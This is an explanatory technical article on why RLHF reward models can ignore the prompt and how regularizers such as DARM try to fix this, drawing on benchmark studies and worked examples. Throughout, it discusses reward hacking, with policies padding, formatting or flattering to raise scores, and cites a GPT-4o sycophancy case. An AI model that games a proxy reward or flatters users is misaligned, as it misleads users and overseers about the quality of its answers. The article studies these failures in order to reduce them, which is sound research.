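# Regularizers that keep reward models sensitive to context and resist reward hacking

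## What a reward model learns and why it can ignore the prompt

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answer with a single number, intended to reflect how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, and having people grade every answer produced during training would cost too much. Developers usually build and use reward models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

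A reward model's score for an answer should depend on the prompt, but standard training does not enforce this. The model can fit the training data well while mostly ignoring the prompt, for instance by favouring longer answers. A language model trained to raise that score will then write long answers whatever the question. Researchers have proposed extra training terms, called regularizers, and related methods to make the score depend on the prompt.

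### From comparisons to a score

The prompt or context, written x, is the request along with any earlier turns or documents that the answer responds to. The response, written y, is the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

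Preference data comes from comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair. Here the chosen response is both more accurate and many times longer, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered.

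Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). The network receives the prompt x and the response y together as one text. Because the network has access to the prompt, if the score doesn't reflect it, the cause is the training.

That training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the response y⁺ to the response y⁻:

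P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313 (with natural logarithms). If training widens the gap to 3, the probability rises to 0.953 and the loss falls to 0.049. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives 1.313. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. The loss on a pair never reaches zero, so widening the gap on a correctly ordered pair always lowers it further.

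The formula uses only the gap between the two responses' scores, so adding any amount c(x) to the score of every response to one prompt cancels out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that comparisons can identify the true reward only up to such a prompt-only offset. Scores can therefore vary greatly between prompts, running high on easy questions and low on hard ones, while the prompt has no effect on the model's preference between any two responses. From here on, context neglect means that the prompt has too little effect on the reward gap.

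With the reward model fitted, the policy is trained to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, reference model),

where the second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for drifting from the model it started as. A cheaper way to use the same score is best-of-N: sample N responses, keep the one that scores highest, and leave the policy's weights alone.

### A score that fits without the prompt

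A reward model can lower its training loss by looking only at responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu et al., 2025) attributes this to the sparsity of the data. There are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so different examples typically contain different response pairs. The loss falls as long as the reward gap within each pair grows, whether or not the prompt contributes to that gap.

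Suppose each response y in the dataset occurs with only one prompt, x(y). For any reward model r that uses the prompt, let g(y) = r(x(y), y). This new score depends only on the response, yet it gives every training pair the same gap as r and therefore the same loss, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two. A network is unlikely to learn g as a lookup table, but it can often infer the prompt from the response, and crude features such as length can also predict many of the preferences without the prompt.

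Chess ratings, which rest on the same kind of model, have this problem to a lesser degree because a few players play many games, so each rating must fit many results. In RLHF, the "players" are prompt–response pairs. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that there are about as many of these pairs as there are comparisons. Most scores are therefore constrained by only one or two results.

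Here is an invented dataset of five preference pairs.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Longer one chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | Air molecules scatter blue light more than red. | It reflects the sea. | Yes |
| How do I boil an egg? | Boil water, lower the egg in, wait eight minutes. | Heat it. | Yes |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. | Jane Austen. | Yes |
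| Suggest a name for a grey cat. | Ash, Pebble or Smoke. | Cat. | Yes |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? One word, please. | Yes. | Yes, and Parliament has sat there since 1927. | No |

In each of the first four pairs the annotator had a good reason for the choice, and in each the better response is also the longer. Now let a reward model score length alone, so that the longer response of every pair leads by the same gap d. Its average loss is

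0.8 · log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.2 · log(1 + e^d),

which is lowest at d = log 4, about 1.39, where it comes to 0.500. That is a fair improvement on the 0.693 of a model with no preferences, and it comes with 80% accuracy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use the same proportion: if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

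The Canberra pair still has a loss of 1.609, which further training can reduce. The model could learn that "one word, please" calls for a short answer, but it could equally learn to give the bare word "Yes" a very high score. The rule "prefer the longer response, unless the other is a bare Yes" orders all five pairs correctly, so the loss can approach zero while the model still ignores the prompt. If a new prompt asks whether Canberra is the capital and since when Parliament has sat there, and the two responses are the same as before, the rule picks "Yes," which leaves the second question unanswered.

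Training data that included the same two responses under two prompts, with opposite labels, would rule out scores that ignore the prompt. If a score depends only on the responses, the gap between the preferred and rejected response must be d in one case and −d in the other. The two losses then add up to at least 2 log 2, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary data collection seldom produces such cases. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a format, used by some projects, in which annotators rank four or more responses to a prompt, but this adds responses for each prompt without placing the same responses under more prompts.

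*RRM* identifies a second gap in the data. Both responses in a pair are normally attempts at the same prompt, so the training data has no examples of a response that answers a different one. The paper also shows formally that when a response-only feature is perfectly correlated with real, prompt-dependent quality, it is impossible to determine from the labels whether the feature influences preference. In real data the correlation is only partial, and in some pairs, like the Canberra one, the feature and quality favor different responses.

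This shows that a reward model can ignore the prompt, but not that it must. The network starts as a language model whose internal features already combine prompt and response, and features that depend on the prompt also lower the loss. We have to measure how much a trained reward model relies on prompt-dependent and prompt-independent features, though Mao and colleagues found that in one released model the reward gaps stayed centred near their original values when random prompts replaced the real ones.

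### What a policy does with such a score

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality that the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes it in terms of a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the learned one. On this account, hacking occurs when training systematically shifts probability towards responses that score well but serve the user worse. Reward hacking is also called reward over-optimisation, which Lambert distinguishes from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but quality declines because the reward was never quite the right measure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes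 a target.

The features that a policy exploits in this way are often artefacts, which are features of the response alone, such as its length or formatting, that correlate with preference labels without making the response better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in quantum physics. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

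Best-of-3 on these answers selects the long wrong one. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy in the same direction more gradually. For the objective given earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant. If β is 0.1, the long wrong answer's reward lead of 0.18 multiplies its odds against the correct one by e^1.8, or about six. This requires no intent to deceive, because training makes high-scoring text more likely and adding words is easier than improving the physics.

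Length is the artefact with the longest record. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 language model outputs with an ordinary reward model and found a strong correlation between score and length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still reports length bias on school mathematics problems, where verbosity can lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer. It sets a sensible standard, that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, which still allows scores to vary with length in other cases.

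*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that thorough explanations tend to earn higher ratings and that users sometimes ask outright for more detail. Whether fifty extra words are padding or help depends on the prompt, which is a strong reason to want a score that uses the prompt instead of only discounting length.

Formatting works in much the same way. *RRM* lists bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" as examples. If chosen responses in the training data contain more bold type than rejected ones, the reward model learns to reward it, and the policy produces more of it where it serves no purpose.

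A reward model can make full use of the prompt and still reward sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth. Lambert recalls an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" got the reply "That's incredibly powerful." Preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive can reinforce such behaviour. General praise is an artefact in the strict sense, since it looks the same under any prompt, but to reward agreement with a user's opinion, a reward model has to pick up that opinion from the prompt. A method that only strengthens dependence on the prompt therefore offers no obvious protection against rewarding such agreement.

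### Entropy, mutual information and regularizers

Discouraging context neglect during training requires a measure of how much the score depends on the prompt. Several of the methods use measures from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose outcomes have probabilities p, it is H(X) = −Σ p log p, in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.722 bits, or 0.500 nats. These values match the two losses from the invented dataset because each label is like a fair coin flip for a model without preferences, and like a flip of the 80/20 coin for a model that only compares the responses' lengths.

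Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known. If a friend reports the result of a fair coin flip correctly 80% of the time, whichever side came up, the report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so it carries 0.278 bits of information about the coin. A guess made without looking would carry none.

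Conditional mutual information asks the same question once a third variable is known. The version that matters most here is

I(X; R | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | X, Y).

A reward model that scores the response alone has I(X; R | Y) = 0, where X is the prompt, Y is the response and R is the reward. I(X; R) can be zero even when the reward depends on the prompt. For example, suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips and R is a lamp that lights when they match. X alone gives no information about the lamp, so I(X; R) = 0, but X determines R once Y is known, so I(X; R | Y) = 1 bit. If the lamp instead lights whenever Y is heads, I(X; R | Y) drops to zero because R depends only on Y.

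A regularizer is a term added to a training loss to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The total becomes

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (regularizer),

with λ setting the weight of the extra term. A familiar regularizer in machine learning penalises large weights, on the view that simpler functions generalise better. In the Canberra example two rules fit all five pairs, one using the prompt and the other a quirk of the word "Yes", and the Bradley–Terry loss is indifferent between them. A term that is lower when the score depends on the prompt would break the tie. If λ is too small, the shortcut survives, and if it is too large, the network gives up accuracy on real preferences to satisfy the added term. There is a practical difficulty as well. Coins have two sides, but nobody can list every prompt and response, so any information-theoretic regularizer for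 text has to work with an estimate or a bound.

### How researchers score the results

RewardBench (Lambert et al.) measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning prompts. Guessing would score 50%. Some of its harder items directly test whether the model neglects context, because the rejected response looks good but answers a different prompt.

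*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Most of its items require choosing the one correct response among four, so guessing earns 25%. The best model in the paper's comparison chose correctly on 98.4% of items with off-topic alternatives, but on only 66.3% of those with a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter u. Even a good reward model can evidently recognize a prompt's topic but miss a specific instruction in it.

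*RM-Bench* (Liu et al.) measures whether a reward model detects small errors of substance and resists differences in style. It presents each right and each wrong response in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, even leading reward models averaged 46.6% on these comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

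Length-controlled AlpacaEval evaluates the final policy by estimating how often a judge model would prefer its responses to a baseline model's if the two were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used 805 instructions with a version of GPT-4 as the judge, fitted a regression to its verdicts, and set the term for length difference to zero. Before the correction, one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the estimate can be wrong for a model whose responses vary too little in length, because the regression then has no short answers, or no long ones, to learn from.

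## Tests of how much trained reward models use the prompt

Researchers test whether a reward model uses the prompt by holding the responses fixed and changing the prompt, since benchmark accuracy does not measure this. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a reward model loses little accuracy when most of the prompt is missing, while in another, almost any wrong prompt makes the scores fall sharply. Part of the explanation is that the same change can affect the score of one response very differently from the reward gap between two responses.

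### Deleting most of the prompt

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. They then deleted increasing amounts of each dialogue's context, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still preferred the response people had chosen. It did so 72.0% of the time with the full context, 71.9% with half of the context tokens deleted, 68.5% with 90% deleted, and 61.8% with 97% deleted.

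With the full context, the model scored 22 points above the 50% expected from guessing. It still scored 18.5 points above chance with a tenth of the context, and 11.8 points above with only 3%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the shortcut of judging mostly by the response.

The order of deletion weakens that conclusion, because the user's latest question usually comes at the end of a dialogue. Dou and colleagues split longer contexts into ten equal segments, had GPT-4o mark the ones that mattered for judging the responses, and found that the relevant segments clustered towards the end. In a 300-token context, the last tenth is 30 tokens, enough for a typical question. Their test therefore removed the least useful text first and overstates how much reward models neglect the context. Deleting the first 90% lowered the score by 3.5 points, and deleting the next 7% lowered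 it by another 6.6.

Redundancy also makes deletion tests hard to interpret. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed when reward models were trained on responses cut to 50% or 40% of their tokens. The deleted text probably still matters to a response's quality, but the remaining text predicts much of what it would reveal. A small loss of accuracy after deletion may therefore mean that the remaining text can substitute for the missing text, even if the model uses both when both are present.

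Dou and colleagues also edited a few dialogues by hand. In one, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips, and a response about preparing meals in advance scores 3.06. In the edited version, the user wants to reduce their environmental impact, and the same response still scores 2.91 although it no longer addresses the user's goal. In another, a user who needs a laptop for office work gets a list of gaming machines, which scores 1.52. The score rises to 2.36 when the final request no longer mentions office work, although the earlier turns still make the user's needs clear.

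In the laptop case, the model seems to rely on the last turn and miss the earlier ones, rather than neglect the prompt in general. Both cases also compare scores under two different prompts, and the standard training loss does not determine the difference between those scores.

### Swapping in a different prompt

Mao and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring reward gaps, the differences in reward between the two responses in a preference pair. They took pairs from two datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and computed each pair's gap with its own prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred around the original values. This test replaces the whole prompt, including the final question, so the result is stronger evidence of context neglect than the masking curve.

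This result needs careful interpretation for three reasons. The centre is an average, so the reward gap for one pair can vary a good deal between prompts without changing it. The pairs came from the model's own training data, so the model may have partly memorised which response was preferred. And a random prompt usually leaves both responses off topic. If the user asks for a sonnet and both responses explain how to boil an egg, it is unclear what the gap should be.

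Mao and colleagues also tried training data on which a response-only score should fail, because the same two responses appear under two prompts with opposite labels. They took SHP, a dataset of preferences drawn from Reddit, and changed half of the prompts to request the longest or the shortest possible response, whichever made the rejected response the right one. A model that used the prompt could learn both sets of preferences without conflict, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way did not. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, against 52.0% after training on the original data alone, and its response-only preferences leaned towards the responses that people had originally rejected. Both averages are close to guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger models, but it suggests that contradictory labels can confuse a reward model without making it use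 the prompt.

### Rescoring under wrong, generic and reworded prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tried a much wider range of substitute prompts on six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took responses from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored every response under its own prompt, under four random prompts from the same dataset, and under a generic instruction such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer2, they also used paraphrases of the original prompt and prompts that set a related task.

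The table gives their results on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. The score drop is the average fall under random prompts, in standard deviations of the original scores. The slopes use only comparisons between responses to the same prompt and show how many standard deviations the score rises when the human rating rises by one standard deviation.

| Reward model | Score drop under random prompts | Responses scoring highest under their own prompt | Slope, own prompt | Slope, random prompts |
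|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.45 | 99% | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.05 | 98% | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.19 | 88% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.95 | 99% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 2.63 | 98% | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.57 | 99% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

If the true prompt were ranked at random against four wrong prompts, it would come first 20% of the time. It came first for at least 98% of responses with five of the six models and for 88% with the sixth. With seven other scorers, including language models prompted to act as judges, the figure ranged from 86% to 99%.

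Two checks support the interpretation that the models detect a mismatch between prompt and response. Paraphrasing the true prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so unfamiliar wording does not explain the drop. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the response with a stock reply that would suit any prompt, it scored higher with the original prompt than with the random ones no more often than chance.

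However, a random prompt is an easy mismatch to detect. When the substitute asked only part of the original question, the average drop shrank to between 0.70 and 1.29 standard deviations, and 69% to 79% of responses scored higher with the original prompt. The same weakness appears on RewardBench 2, where these six models chose correctly on only 30% to 49% of the items with precise instructions.

The training objective had some effect on how much the model used the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned one 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 pairs in several ways. Wrong prompts lowered the score by 2.00 standard deviations with the Bradley–Terry loss and by 2.75 with a regression loss, which fits the score directly to the human ratings. Both versions agreed with about 75% of human preferences on held-out pairs, so pairwise accuracy did not reveal the difference.

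The results depended on formatting. Five of the six released models normally receive a special marker at the end of the text. Removing it cut the drop under random prompts from 3.25 to 0.28 standard deviations for URM and from 3.16 to 0.51 for the Skywork Qwen model, both measured on HelpSteer2. Leaving out the marker by mistake would therefore suggest severe context neglect in models that show little sign of it in normal use.

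### How a score can collapse while the gap stays put

Suppose a reward model's score consists of a quality term that depends only on the response, less a penalty M if the response is off topic:

r(x, y) = q(y) − M · m(x, y), where m is 0 for an on-topic response and 1 for an off-topic one.

Suppose two responses written for the same prompt have quality terms of 1 and 0, and M is 3. They score 1 and 0 under their own prompt, and −2 and −3 under an unrelated prompt. Each response loses 3 points, but the gap between them stays at 1. This model would do perfectly in the wrong-prompt test and look entirely prompt-blind in the swapping test. Both results would be correct, because the first test compares each response's own scores under the two prompts, while the second compares the gap between the responses.

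A topic penalty is still useful because it stops a policy from earning high reward by giving the same polished response to every request, and it eliminates off-topic samples in best-of-N. But a policy in training mostly produces on-topic responses, and the penalty doesn't help choose between them. Padding, formatting and flattery can therefore still increase the reward of an on-topic response.

The slopes in the table show how closely real models resemble this simple one. If they matched it exactly, the slope would stay positive under any prompt and change only with the overall spread of the scores. Instead, it fell for all six models, and for three it turned negative, which a change in spread cannot explain. A likely reason is that better responses tend to be more specific to their prompt, so their scores drop more when the prompt changes. The Tulu model came closest to the simple pattern.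 On HelpSteer2, its slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.23, while the Skywork Llama model's fell from 0.46 to 0.06.

These slopes make it unsafe to generalise from QRM-Llama3-8B, the model Mao and colleagues tested. Context neglect in the reward gap seems to be severe in some released models and much milder in others. The slopes don't directly contradict Mao and colleagues' result, since that test used a different model and a slope captures only the part of a gap that follows human ratings.

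### The prompt-only offset

A score can also depend on the prompt through the offset c(x), which is the same for every response. The offset cancels out of every reward gap, so r(x, y) and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) have the same Bradley–Terry loss on any set of preference pairs. Best-of-N picks the same response with either, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty is also the same. That policy weights each response by e^(r/β), so the offset multiplies all the weights for a prompt by e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore advises judging such a model by its held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream effects, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

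The offset matters only when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer may keep the best-scoring 30% of a large pool of responses as training data, or accept every response above a fixed threshold. In either case, c(x) can cause all the responses to one prompt to be kept or rejected. It also affects any test that compares the score of one response under two prompts, because the difference includes c(x) − c(x′). The plant-based diet example has this flaw, since the response could become less suitable while a higher offset kept its score steady.

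Bradley–Terry training leaves the offset free, so it could be noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to remove it by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve separately generated responses, which preserved the ranking within every prompt. They then selected the top 30% of the HelpSteer pool (454 responses) twice, once by the original scores and once by the adjusted ones.

The adjustment made the selection worse for all six models. Responses selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible choice. Subtracting the averages lowered these ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For every model, it also reduced compliance with instructions on IFEval, a set of prompts with automatically checkable requirements. On a set of news summaries, it made the results worse for five of the six models.

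On HelpSteer, differences in score between prompts partly reflected differences in human ratings, and much of this came from reading the prompt. The average score for a prompt correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Replacing the prompt with a generic instruction reduced the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15. The results on HelpSteer2 are less favorable. Average human ratings there differ between prompts by little more than chance would produce, but 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lay between prompts.

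Training can pin the offset down if people rate responses instead of only comparing them. Let hᵢ be the rating of response i to a prompt, rᵢ its score, eᵢ = rᵢ − hᵢ the error, and ē the average error for that prompt. The squared-error loss splits into two parts:

average of eᵢ² = average of (eᵢ − ē)² + ē².

The first part of the loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second ties the prompt's average score to its average rating, and the Bradley–Terry loss has no such part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and compared the average ratings of the 30% of responses each model scored highest. The average was 3.345 with the full loss, 3.234 when the average ratings were shuffled among prompts, and 3.226 without the second part. But the version without the second part was the best at ranking responses to the same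 prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3% for the full loss. A benchmark that compares responses only within prompts would have given its highest score to the model that was worst at selecting data.

It is not yet known whether better data selection leads to a better policy. A preliminary comparison found no difference between policies trained on data filtered by the original scores and those trained on data filtered by the adjusted scores. An offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt is harmless in ordinary RLHF, but it can distort measurements of prompt dependence. If r(x, y) = q(y) + c(x), the conditional mutual information I(X; R | Y) can be large even though the prompt never affects which response is preferred. A training term that rewards any dependence of the score on the prompt could therefore be satisfied by inflating c(x), without making preferences depend on the prompt.

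### Contexts that should reverse the preference

With random prompts, the correct reward gap is unclear. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a dataset that avoids this problem, called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each item has one prompt, two responses and two added contexts, and each context makes a different response the better one. In one item, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class, and the other covers profits, which suits a student preparing for a business competition.

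GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and people agreed with its labels on at least 95% of a small sample. Models scored about 50% without the added context, as intended. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, reached 87.6% when the context stated what mattered in the response. It reached 77.3% when the context only described the user's situation and the model had to infer what mattered. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller reward model on similar data, and it reached 98.5% with the first kind of context and 96.2% with the second. The usual architecture can evidently make good use of context when the training data requires it.

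Dou and colleagues' HH-RLHF model did far worse on the same data, failing to reverse its preference in 81% of cases when the scenario changed. The two studies report different measures, but accuracy can be converted to a minimum rate of correct reversals. A model that keeps the same preference in both contexts is right in only one of them, so an accuracy of a requires correct reversals in at least 2a − 1 of the items. UltraRM's 77.3% accuracy implies correct reversals in roughly 55% or more of the items, against 19% for the HH-RLHF model. The models differ in both size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

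Even the better models had trouble when the context conflicted with ordinary notions of quality. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction saying that the user wanted bad examples, so poor responses should get higher ratings. On a sample of real conversations, UltraRM still chose the normally preferred response 71.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, went from choosing that response 72.0% of the time to 39.3%. Few users make such a request, but it clearly separates reading an instruction from recognising good prose.

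### Long contexts

Much of the information a response should take into account may be thousands of tokens back, in a document or in the record of an agent's earlier steps. Tang, Ji and colleagues (*LongRM*, 2025) built Long-RewardBench for such cases, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They first tested four generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of producing a score. Below 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was almost always right when questions concerned a single document. At 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four fell below 50%, the level of random guessing, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths.

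Context neglect only partly explains the low accuracy. At 128,000 tokens, one model with 70 billion parameters scored 0% on long reasoning problems, much worse than if it had ignored the context and guessed. Tang and colleagues found that models often failed to give their verdict in the required format or wrote an explanation that contradicted it. These failures can lower accuracy even when a model has found the relevant passage. A reward model that outputs a number cannot fail in these two ways, so the results do not directly apply to it.

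Extending the context window alone made one model worse on short prompts. Tang and colleagues instead constructed training examples in which the correct verdict was known. They had a strong model judge the responses using only the relevant passages, then put the irrelevant text back to restore the original length. A second stage of training favoured verdicts that matched their explanations. These steps raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 31.3% to 43.9%, slightly above the 40.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading commercial model. Random choice would average 37.5% on this benchmark, so both models were still less than 7 points above chance in late 2025.

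### How much neglect is an error

Some preferences should not change with the prompt. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Preferring a coherent response to a garbled one is close to basic, but preferring a technical explanation to a simple one is non-basic because it depends on who is asking.

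The mix of basic and non-basic preferences in a dataset largely determines how much a model appears to use the context. On RPR, where every preference is non-basic by design, adding a sentence of context raised UltraRM's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.6%. On Preference Bench, another dataset with stated criteria, context raised it only from 88.8% to 91.0%. UltraRM was no less able to use context there, but context made less difference because one response was usually better whatever the criteria.

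A reward model can ignore the prompt entirely and still have high average accuracy. If the right choice depends on the prompt in 10% of pairs, a model that ignores the prompt but is otherwise perfect will guess on those pairs and score 95% overall. The 5% of errors can matter more than it seems once a policy is trained on the model's rewards, because the policy shifts towards responses the model overrates.

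To tell when a reward model is wrong to ignore a change of prompt, researchers would need human preferences between the same two responses under several realistic prompts. They could then check whether the reward gap changes when those preferences do. RPR comes closest, but its contexts are synthetic and all of them reverse the preference. The masking, swapping and rescoring experiments have no human judgements for the altered prompts, so they can show that a gap stayed the same but not that it should have changed. The same problem affects training, because a regularizer that penalises every preference that survives a change of prompt would also penalise the preference for coherent text.

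## Conditional mutual information as a training term (DARM)

Distribution-Aware Reward Modeling (DARM) adds a term to the training loss that favours scores that depend on the context. The term raises the conditional mutual information between the context and the predicted reward, given the response. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces context neglect to training pairs in which the quality of a response depends only weakly on the context. These pairs encourage the reward model to ignore the context, which makes it less accurate.

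The paper's abstract reports that reward models trained with DARM scored responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, both on data like the training set and on data unlike it, and that policies trained on their rewards were better aligned. Ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time, indicated that every component was necessary. The abstract does not give effect sizes. The analysis below is derived from the definition of conditional mutual information, so DARM's own estimator may differ from the ones described here.

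### How weakly dependent data leads to neglect

The preference for a coherent response over a garbled one holds under almost any prompt, so a reward model can fit it using features of the responses alone. Deleting such pairs would remove accurate information about quality from the training data.

The harm comes from their effect on other pairs. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient with respect to a pair's reward gap has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. This is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.047 at a gap of 3. Suppose the right choice in a pair depends on the prompt, but the chosen response is also longer and more polished. If the model has already learned to reward length and polish, those features alone might produce a gap of 3, and the pair would lose more than 90% of its influence on training before the model had learned anything from the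 prompt.

A regularizer lets the developer keep all the data and add a separate incentive to use the prompt.

### The objective

In its general form, the loss is

loss = Bradley–Terry loss − λ · I(X; R | Y),

with λ greater than zero. The minus sign means that training lowers the loss by raising the information.

A trained reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and response, so H(R | X, Y) is zero and I(X; R | Y) equals H(R | Y). The term therefore measures how much the score of a fixed response varies from prompt to prompt.

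The exact conditional mutual information is a poor training target because entropy depends on how often each value occurs, regardless of how far apart the values are. If a response scores 1.000 under one prompt and 1.001 under another, those scores carry as much information as scores of 1 and 6. Almost any network scores a response slightly differently under different prompts, so the exact quantity is close to its maximum before training begins.

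Adding random noise to the score makes the mutual information depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, and there are two equally likely prompts. If a response's two scores are 0.1s apart, the noisy score carries about 0.002 bits of information about the prompt. At 2s apart it carries about 0.49 bits, and at 5s nearly 1 bit. The developer has to choose s as well as λ, because s determines how far apart the scores must be to carry much information.

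Conditioning on the response is essential for detecting context neglect. *InfoPO* (2025) also uses conditional mutual information in preference learning, but conditions on the prompt. It interprets direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, as maximizing the information between the response and a preference variable given the prompt. That quantity can be high even when the prompt has no effect on the score. Suppose one response always scores 1, another always scores 0, and both are equally likely under every prompt. The response then determines the score, so I(Y; R | X) is 1 bit.

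### Why the term needs swapped prompts

Mutual information is symmetric, so the regularizer can also be written as

I(X; R | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | R, Y) ≤ H(X | Y).

The inequality holds because entropy over a countable set, such as the set of possible prompts, cannot be negative. In ordinary preference data, nearly every response occurs with only one prompt (a few short ones, such as "Yes" or a stock refusal, are exceptions), so H(X | Y) is close to zero. The term is therefore almost zero on the original data for every possible reward model and provides almost no training signal.

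Developers have to create the missing variation by scoring each response under prompts it was not written for. If a response is equally likely to appear with any of K prompts, H(X | Y) rises to log K.

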